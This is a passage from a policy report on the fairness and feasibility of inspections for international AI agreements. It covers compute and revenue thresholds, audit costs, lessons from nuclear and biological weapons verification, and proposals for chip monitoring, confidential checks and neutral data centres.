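The New York duties in the table begin only in January. In the EU, American closed laboratories are themselves in the position described in the "foreign developer" row, but OpenAI and Anthropic have large European businesses to lose. This is probably why the Commission can get answers from them more easily than from a Chinese company that gives its model away.

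### Whether the exemptions create a loophole

Supporters of the open-source exemption argue that small developers contribute to research and competition, and that paperwork could discourage them from publishing. A ten-person university group would notice the loss if one member spent half a year writing documents for the AI Office. Those documents would also be of limited use, since outsiders can already examine the group's model.

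Critics can reply that the law should treat open models more strictly, because a dangerous model is more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. Under the AI Act, this objection applies mainly to models below 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes systemic risk at that threshold and ends its exemption for open models there. Below the threshold, the exemption removes only documentation and representation duties. A developer with a dangerous model below the threshold would owe the Commission few risk assessments, whether it published the model or sold access to it.

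The threshold looks like a bigger loophole than the exemption. V4-Pro may be below the threshold, although DeepSeek says it is only months behind the best closed models. If developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it has to find out about the model and justify the designation, whereas above the threshold the developer must notify the Commission. For an open-weight model, the designation may come after the release.

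The revenue threshold in the American laws has a similar weakness. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could afford a training run above 10^26 operations and still have only the lighter duties, even though its model would be no safer than the same model from a company with more sales. Lawmakers can defend the threshold as a way to spare small businesses, but it also spares companies large enough to spend $140 million on computing for one run.

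Companies may also restructure to avoid being the responsible party. Oxford Law Blogs describes firms that split development among several entities or separate it from sales, but argues that the AI Act limits the benefit because responsibility under the Act depends on who actually controls the model. California prevents one form of this by counting the revenue of affiliates.

### Whether audits entrench large firms

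An independent audit could show the public whether a company follows its own safety plan. Without one, outsiders must rely on the company's own account, which it has an obvious interest in making favourable. The opposing worry is that large firms can afford audits more easily, so a requirement meant to control them could protect them from competitors.

The companies that have to pay for an audit can probably afford it. If an audit costs $3 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6 per cent of that revenue on it, and companies below a revenue threshold pay nothing. The European fines are harder on small firms. The maximum fine for a company with €20 million in turnover is €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales, compared with 3 per cent for a company with €50 billion. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to demand the maximum from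 a small firm for a minor offence, but a cautious investor may still worry about it.

A developer could have more trouble finding an auditor than paying one. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators are still few and that their methods may be inconsistent. OpenAI and Anthropic already have agreements with some of the best-known evaluators, so a newcomer may have to wait. The EU's independence rules could make the shortage worse for the Commission, which must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous year before choosing that expert. METR and Apollo have such agreements with the companies they evaluate, which might count against them.

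The six signatories of the White House Accord also have a chance to shape future rules, an advantage that money cannot easily buy. They have agreed to meet regularly and write common standards, and the accord says that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. If that happened, six large companies would have drafted the standards their competitors had to meet. They would naturally choose standards that suit the way they already work, such as requiring a large internal team and a board committee, which a developer with twenty people does not have. Open-weight developers outside the group, whose main safety problem is what happens after release, would have had no say.

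## How nuclear and biological weapons talks dealt with unequal exposure

Governments have argued before about who bears the burden of inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave some states heavier duties than others, and several of those states objected. A draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have given every member the same duties, but the United States, which thought it had the most to lose, rejected it in 2001.

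### Why West Germany and Japan objected

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire any. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards, meaning accounting rules and inspections, to all their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-armed states to accept safeguards.

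During the negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, including West Germany, opposed this arrangement. They feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and that inspectors with access to buildings and records would learn trade secrets, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. These are the two kinds of loss, compliance costs and leaks, that make up verification exposure.

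Competition made both losses worse. If a German and an American company bid for the same fuel contract, the German company might have to stop production for a stocktaking and show inspectors how its plant worked. The American company would have neither problem, because its government already had nuclear weapons. By late 1967 this complaint had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

### President Johnson's offer

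On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty began. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Neither offer changed the treaty, which still did not require nuclear-armed states to accept safeguards.

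In 1970 and 1971, nearly 50 governments worked out how safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would operate. They realised that the United States and Britain had as many facilities eligible for inspection as all the members without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting all the American and British facilities would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, even though both countries could legally use the inspected material in weapons.

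Australia and others proposed that the IAEA fully inspect only those American and British facilities that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. The countries that had complained mainly wanted inspectors in the plants that competed with their own, so they did not insist on equal inspection.

### What the American agreement covered

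The United States signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA (INFCIRC/288) in November 1977, and it took effect in December 1980. According to its preamble, the agreement is meant to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a "commercial disadvantage".

| | Non-nuclear member of the treaty | United States under INFCIRC/288 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities covered | All peaceful nuclear activities | Those on a list that the United States draws up, which leaves out sites with direct national security significance |
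| Facilities inspected | Covered facilities in general | Those the IAEA picks from the list |
| Procedures at an inspected plant | Standard IAEA procedures | The same procedures |
| What inspectors try to detect | Diversion of material to nuclear weapons | Removal of material in ways the agreement does not allow |
| Right to withdraw a facility | None for weapons work | At any time |

According to the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States normally has to notify the IAEA before it withdraws a facility from inspection, but in exceptional circumstances it can do so without prior notice. It can also move nuclear material from an inspected plant to a site closed to inspectors. No ban on nuclear weapons applied to the United States, so inspectors could not have caught it breaking one.

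Inspecting only some plants created a new fairness problem, this time between American companies, because a fuel manufacturer under inspection could complain that its domestic rivals were not. The agreement therefore requires the IAEA to take account of the American government's duty not to discriminate between similar firms. A separate protocol also lets the IAEA require reports from plants it does not routinely inspect.

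### How many facilities the IAEA inspected

The United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 eligible facilities in December 1980. In early 1981 the agency picked three for full inspection: two power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. Until 1988 it replaced them about every two years with another fuel plant and two more reactors.

According to the NRC, which regulates civil nuclear plants in the United States, the IAEA selected and inspected 13 NRC-licensed facilities between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. That is about 5 per cent of the more than 250 licensed facilities eligible today. Four facilities currently send reports to the IAEA under the protocol.

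The NRC's count excludes Department of Energy sites, a few of which the IAEA also inspected. From 1983 to 1985, IAEA inspectors had limited rights to make unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. In the 1990s the United States also placed some surplus weapons material under safeguards. Its main aim, which had little to do with the commercial complaint of 1967, was to show that it would not use the material in weapons again.

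The imbalance persists worldwide. The IAEA's figures for 2023 show 688 facilities under safeguards in places with comprehensive agreements, but only 10 in the treaty's five nuclear-armed members combined. One of those 10 was a power reactor, compared with 248 of the 688, although the United States alone has more than 90 power reactors.

Counting facilities understates how much the inspectors cover. The five countries' voluntary agreements covered about 16 per cent of all nuclear material under safeguards, and about 90 per cent of the plutonium separated from used fuel, measured in amounts that might be enough for one bomb. But four of the ten facilities were storage sites, which probably hold fewer trade secrets than a fuel plant.

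### Whether the offer answered the complaint

The offer succeeded politically. The State Department calls the American and British offers "instrumental" in winning over the main industrial countries. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but West Germany and Japan also stressed the importance of the offers in public. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before the United States had signed the agreement with the IAEA that would put its offer into effect.

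The offer did much less to equalise the burden. Suppose that each year of inspection carries a 1 per cent chance of leaking a plant's production methods. A German plant inspected for 20 years would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak. An American plant inspected for two years would have a 2 per cent chance, and most American plants would face no risk from inspection.

However, the burden was more even among fuel manufacturers, where competition mattered most. By the end of 1984 the IAEA had selected every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting. Most American reactors never received inspectors, but reactors sell electricity locally, so one in Ohio hardly competes with one in Bavaria. The 5 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the remaining commercial handicap.

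Thirty years later, in 1998, the United States addressed the same complaint again by signing an Additional Protocol, which requires it to report on more activities and gives inspectors wider access, again with an exclusion for national security. According to the NRC's *International Safeguards*, the United States had no obligation to accept the protocol and did so partly to show that other countries would not suffer commercially if they did the same.

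### Industry and biodefence against the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but provides for no routine inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

Under Tóth's text, states would have declared the laboratories and factories most relevant to the convention. These included biodefence sites, where researchers study dangerous germs to develop protection against them. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random, followed up unclear declarations and investigated suspected violations.

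On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft biological weapons protocol, even with changes. He objected on behalf of both private companies and the state (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Companies risked exposing trade secrets through ordinary details. A factory's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profit, and the layout of its equipment can show why it is more efficient than others. The draft let companies shield such information, but Mahley argued that inspectors might still infer it from what they saw. Heavy use of those protections could also look suspicious. A competitor or hostile government could then make a false accusation, which the company might be able to disprove only by revealing more.

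Mahley said the United States had more national security interests at risk on biodefence than any other participant because it had described the most extensive programme. Declaring everything would expose too much of that programme, but declaring only part would let a government that wanted biological weapons hide its work at sites it did not have to declare.

The two objections reinforced each other. Each exemption that protected a company or a biodefence laboratory made inspections less likely to find a violation, which gave the United States less reason to accept the exposure that remained. Mahley said that thousands, or even tens of thousands, of American facilities might be relevant to the convention. States would have declared only some such facilities, and inspectors would have visited only a sample of those declared. Most visits would also have been to the countries least likely to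 be making weapons, because most biological work happens there.

Other countries were not equally exposed, and some were impatient with these concerns. Mahley quoted a delegation that called commercial secrets "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and wanted mentions of them removed from the text. Some states also wanted to end the export controls that the United States and others use to restrict sales of biological equipment. Mahley refused this outright, so secrecy was not the only reason for the rejection, and the talks might have stalled over export controls anyway.

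### The case for the protocol

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision a huge mistake. They pointed out that more than 50 of about 55 participating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. Some of this support may have been insincere. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that some delegates suspected others of endorsing the text to "score cheap points" before an American refusal everyone expected.

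Pearson and colleagues argued that the United States should have compared the protocol with the existing convention, which left governments to rely on press reports, intelligence and patchy voluntary information. They also rejected the idea that states would have to list every laboratory. National surveys had found that Canada would declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total.

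American demands had created some of the gaps that Mahley criticised. The United States had persuaded negotiators to require full declarations only from larger biodefence sites, while smaller ones would appear on a list with few details and no follow-up. Pearson and colleagues thought it illogical to demand these exclusions and then reject the text as incomplete. They added that states did not have to disclose weaknesses or secret national security information in their biodefence declarations, and that other states with biodefence programmes had not objected.

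Pearson and colleagues also considered the commercial risk small. Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had also warned that inspections would harm innocent factories, and Pearson and colleagues said experience had proved those warnings wrong. Under the biological protocol, inspectors would have made random visits to about 3.6 per cent of declared sites each year, assuming 2,500 sites worldwide. At that rate, a site would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years.

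This answers Mahley's worry about leaks better than his doubts about detection, because rare visits expose few secrets but also give inspectors few chances to find anything. Pearson and colleagues replied that the visits were meant to build confidence, and that a government doing forbidden work could never be sure it would escape notice. The United States wanted more than that in return for exposing its companies and biodefence laboratories.

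The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Mahley complained that inspectors would spend most of their time in countries that nobody suspected. Pearson and colleagues answered that states would never accept a system that sorted them into suspects and non-suspects. But applying the same rule to every country would still have sent more inspectors to those with more laboratories.

The United States also rejected any further effort to negotiate such a protocol (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*). The European Union, Japan and many other governments expressed disappointment. The convention still has no standing inspection system.

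### What carries over to AI

A gesture like Johnson's could help if the United States and China agreed limits on AI and then asked other countries to accept inspections. A French laboratory might object that inspectors could learn its training methods while an American competitor kept its own methods secret. The United States could respond by listing its civilian data centres and letting inspectors choose a few to visit, especially those of laboratories that compete with the French one. That might be enough to persuade France to sign, even if inspectors never visited most American sites.

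The same symbolic gesture of fairness would not work between the United States and China if both had accepted limits. American negotiators could reserve the right to withdraw nuclear facilities from the IAEA's list because the treaty allowed the United States to make weapons. If an AI agreement banned certain training runs, a government with that right could remove a data centre from the list and start a banned run there. The other side would need inspections that could detect such violations.

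The biological talks are a closer parallel than the nuclear ones for the secrets inside a data centre. War on the Rocks compares AI computing with missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, and with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large data centre falls between them because it is easy to see, but the same chips can serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once.

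A laboratory that wants to protect its training methods and an army that wants to hide its computing reserve could oppose the same inspection, but a concession that satisfies one might not satisfy the other. For example, sealed equipment that kept a company's code secret could still show how much computing the site had available for a war.

As long as very large models need thousands of advanced chips, AI inspectors would have far fewer relevant sites to cover than the tens of thousands of biological facilities that worried Mahley. A list of large data centres could also be much more complete than a list of those facilities, which weakens his argument that inspectors would see only a sample of a sample.

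The nuclear comparison also has limits. Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the IAEA's verification tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model removes nothing, so the nearest equivalent is counting chips. Krawec considers detailed hardware inventories a sound idea but rates their feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. The IAEA already existed when Johnson made his offer, but a government that wanted to open its data centres in the same way would first have to help create an inspectorate.

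## Whether one rule for all developers is fair

The test rule requires the same of every developer, but its four checks involve different secrets for each. The table shows the main secret at stake and whether it is already public. The choice of main secret is a judgement, as is the public status of entries marked "probably".

| Developer | Made as claimed | Required properties | Known data centres | No hidden sites |
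|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | Training methods: secret | Weights: secret | Experiments and next models: secret | Expansion plans: partly public |
| Open-weight developer such as DeepSeek | Training data and full code: secret | Training data: secret, though the weights are public | Experiments and next models: secret | Number and origin of chips: secret |
| Fully open project | Nothing important: others can obtain or rebuild everything | Nothing important: the model and its data are open to study | Other users' work on shared machines: secret | Probably nothing important |
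| Hyperscaler serving customers | Customers' training methods: secret unless they publish them | Customers' weights and data: secret unless they publish them | Customers' names and share of chips in use: secret | Chip orders and building plans: partly public |
| Gulf developer | Methods behind its next large model: probably secret | Weights of that model: probably secret | Customers and their usage: secret, though American officials may see some of it | Sites with the most valuable chips: partly public |
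| Military programme | Intelligence sources in the training data: secret | The model's weaknesses: secret | Reserve computing: secret | Computing on military bases: probably secret |

What a developer publishes changes the entries for the two model checks but barely affects those for the two chip checks. None of these developers, not even the Swiss team behind Apertus, publishes a full record of what its chips do.

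### Equal duties, equal costs and equal assurance

A developer that calls the rule unfair could mean that others have lighter duties, that it has to spend a larger share of its money on compliance, or that the Verifier accepts more of its competitors' claims without checking them. A rule can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in the others.

The test rule gives every developer the same duties, which is the simplest kind of rule to write. It also prevents favouritism, because nobody has to decide which developers deserve suspicion. But equal duties can be a much heavier burden for small developers. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10 per cent of a $50 million budget and 0.01 per cent of a $50 billion one. For both developers to pay the same share of their budgets, either the large one would have to pay $5 billion or the small one $5,000, which might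 not cover the inspectors' travel.

Estimates of the cost of regulation are a poor guide to the cost of treaty inspections, which would also involve monitoring equipment and idle machines. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate from 2021, before the EU's AI Act was final, that the Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which nearly a quarter of founders said they had spent over 30 per cent of their budgets on compliance. The survey, which an industry association helped to publish, covered European technology rules in general. Its more useful finding is that much of the cost came from not knowing what the rules would require. An inspectorate could reduce that cost by publishing its procedures early.

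Equal assurance means that the Verifier is equally confident about every developer. An agreement between rivals needs this most, because a government that wants to cheat will use whichever developer the inspectors understand least. Equal assurance usually requires unequal duties for developers. The Verifier could learn how Ai2 trained OLMo 3 from public files. For V4-Pro it would need DeepSeek's cooperation, and for a military model it would need equipment that an army trusts with its secrets.

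*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of leading AI developers into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. A treaty between rivals would need assurance close to the highest level, which no large developer could provide today, even if it were willing.

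### Whether less access can give the same assurance

A closed laboratory would have less to fear if an inspector could reach the same confidence with less access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how far an auditor can make up for restricted access in other ways. Their auditors were small neural networks trained to judge other models. They varied how much of a model the auditor could access, how many queries it could send and how large the auditor was.

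How much an auditor gained from seeing inside the model depended on the task. Asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside when the task was to estimate how differently small models treated two groups. Seeing inside was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. To detect lies by four open-weight language models, the auditor needed to see one internal layer, but deeper access was not crucial.

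For at least some rules, an inspector might therefore accept several thousand extra answers from a closed laboratory instead of looking inside its model. But the case of swapped answers is closest to what a treaty inspector would worry about, and in that case the auditor needed access. More questions also make distillation easier, and Goyal and colleagues note that people can use them to extract training data. The experiments tested only how models behave, so they offer no substitute for the code and data an inspector needs to repeat part of a training run.

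### Publishing, staying small and claiming secrecy

Developers can lawfully reduce what they must do to comply in three ways. Publishing a model's weights satisfies much of the check on required properties after release, but not the part about training data. If a treaty excused open-weight developers from inspection, they would avoid the rest of that check and all of the other three checks. A developer that published its data and training code as well as its weights would satisfy the check on how it made the model, but only for that model.

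A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP has no run to declare, so it avoids both checks on models, and nobody confirms how it made its models or what they can do. The two checks on chips still matter, because the Verifier uses them to confirm that the developer stayed below the threshold. A site with fewer than about 790 of the chips in the earlier calculations satisfies the accounting check almost automatically, since it could not finish a 10^25 FLOP run within a year. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips is too large to pass this way. Declaring a small site also doesn't show that a developer has no hidden ones.

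*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers compute thresholds fair to small developers. It found that fewer than ten developers had models trained with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations at the time, and it cites an estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million. The paper would also cover people who train an existing model further, but only if they use more than 15 per cent of the computing used to train the original, which few small organisations could afford.

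A developer that claims state secrecy avoids all four checks without satisfying any of them. Governments have reached agreements before by leaving out what they could not agree to inspect. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in 1963 to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. It ended their tests in the atmosphere, but both countries kept testing underground for decades. An AI agreement could likewise achieve something even if it left out military computing.

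### Cautious developers and wider inspections

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed several criteria for policies on AI systems that do AI research, including that the policies should "avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries". IFP was writing about near-term American policy, but the criterion is also useful for judging inspections.

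An exemption for published weights would be unfair. A laboratory that withheld a model's weights because it feared misuse would have to admit inspectors, while one that released a similar model without much thought would not. An exemption that governments could claim for themselves would also be unfair, since a country that opened its military sites would give away information to one that kept its own closed. A threshold is fairer, because a cautious developer can reduce its duties by training smaller models.

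IFP's own programme is less even-handed between countries. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain more leverage in negotiations. They recommend tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. They also recommend preparing verification measures with China, but Beijing would be unlikely to believe that the criterion protected it.

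The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues for much wider inspections. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. It also warns that monitoring only large data centres would encourage cheats to spread training over many small ones.

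MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips.

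This would leave fewer places hidden from the Verifier and so improve assurance about every developer. It would also affect people whom the test rule does not cover. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours, so a university group would need approval for an experiment that cost about $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of Apertus or OLMo 3. Since the draft is meant to preserve current AI applications, companies could probably keep selling larger models trained before the ban. All developers would have the same duties, but those that had trained large models early would keep their advantage.

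Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information. They accept both because they think an uncontrolled race could end in human extinction. Baker and colleagues prefer not to check small-scale computing, since that would require more precise methods and might intrude even on consumer hardware. They think this limit protects against government overreach, but concede that an advanced model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

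If an agreement only limits very large training runs, MIRI's argument for starting inspections early is stronger than its argument for such low thresholds. Inspectors could visit large sites now and add smaller sites later if developers turned out to be able to combine those cheaply.

### Attaching duties to computing and scale

Rules could apply to any group of chips above a certain capacity, regardless of who owned it or what happened to the finished model. Closed laboratories would gain, because no competitor could escape inspection by publishing its weights or moving its project into a ministry. The rules would also cover models that never reach the market. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would partly do this by requiring confidential reports on the risks of models that developers use internally, according to Fist and colleagues.

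Armed forces would object to losing their special treatment under a single rule, and so would any open-weight developers that had hoped for special treatment. Negotiators would also have to decide which chips to count. Harack and colleagues note that exempting less powerful hardware, such as gaming chips, would make an agreement much easier to carry out but leave a significant share of AI work ungoverned. Counting chips would not settle whether a cloud company or its customer has to explain a computing job, so their contracts would have to specify this.

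Duties could also increase as a developer grows. Illinois will require annual independent audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Tam's *United States* notes that the audits begin in 2028, while the federal proposals have yet to become law. The FRONTIER Act would add a further tier, requiring continuing assessment by a licensed organisation only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X.

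Small developers gain most from such tiers. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that start-ups and open-source developers have the fewest ways to avoid the burden of state AI laws, because they cannot easily withdraw from one state or pass the cost on to customers. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their point about passing on the cost does hold for developers that give their models away, since those developers have no price to raise.

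Large companies would object to tiers based on revenue, and such tiers would suit a treaty poorly because armies have no revenue. Tiers based on computing power would work for both companies and governments, but would still miss a small model with dangerous abilities.

### Confidential checks and shared costs

Confidential checking would lower the risk of leaks without exempting any developer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organisations, without showing one another the data. This method also protects the tester, because a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

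Harack thinks developers and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today for commercial models. Closed laboratories would therefore gain soonest. He doubts current versions would protect state secrets from the United States or China, so armies would have good reason to object. He says one system could eventually show compliance with company standards, national laws and treaties, which would save developers from proving much the same thing several times.

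War on the Rocks warns that a series of routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power-use data and job advertisements. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The article says the inspected side should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but it is unclear whether anyone can build a system for this that would withstand a hostile state.

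Shared funding would deal with compliance costs more directly. Suppose inspections cost $5 million a year for each of 20 developers, and the developers split the $100 million total in proportion to the computing they use. A developer with a $50 million budget and 0.05 per cent of the computing would pay $50,000, or 0.1 per cent of its budget. One with a $50 billion budget and 40 per cent of the computing would pay $40 million, or 0.08 per cent. All would face the same inspections and pay a similar share of their budgets.

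The large developer might reasonably ask why it should subsidise its competitors. Governments could pay instead, though taxpayers may not want to cover the costs of profitable companies. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to audits that the audited company pays for, because an auditor may be reluctant to upset its customer, whatever the customer's size.

IFP proposes that the United States spend at least $84 million a year on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main testing body, more than five times the current budget. The centre would lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology and build test equipment that companies and nonprofits could also use. Small developers would not have to invent their own methods, but large members could steer the consortium towards equipment that suits their data centres, and public money would not prevent leaks.

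### Neutral ground and reciprocal visits

A laboratory facing inspectors from a rival state would gain most from the shared, neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, since it would not have to put its secrets on the rival's machines. Smaller countries might also gain if they could share the centre instead of each building their own.

States would probably argue about where to put the centre. The host might be able to seize the equipment if the agreement collapsed, and a successful attack could expose several developers at once. Inspectors at the centre would also check only what developers brought to it, so they would still have to account for known data centres and look for hidden ones. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers for armies that want to keep the location of their computing secret. Inspectors would verify and monitor these data centres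 but the owner could move them to undisclosed places, though nobody has shown that this would work.

Reciprocal access to state sites would address the complaint that private companies bear inspections on behalf of governments that refuse inspection themselves. Commercial laboratories would gain, because their governments could not so easily offer them for inspection in place of military programmes. G42 and Humain, which accepted one-sided American monitoring, would gain even more. President Johnson's 1967 offer showed that even limited access to the stronger party's sites can win over other countries.

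Armed forces on both sides would object, but perhaps not equally. War on the Rocks points out that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring that would give its rival early warning. The country that is behind may welcome such monitoring.

Equal numbers of visits would not produce equal exposure either. If two armies each opened one site, and the first army's site held 60 per cent of its chips while the second's held 5 per cent, the first army would reveal far more. Negotiators could instead require each army to open sites holding the same share of its chips, but both armies would first have to disclose how many chips they had.
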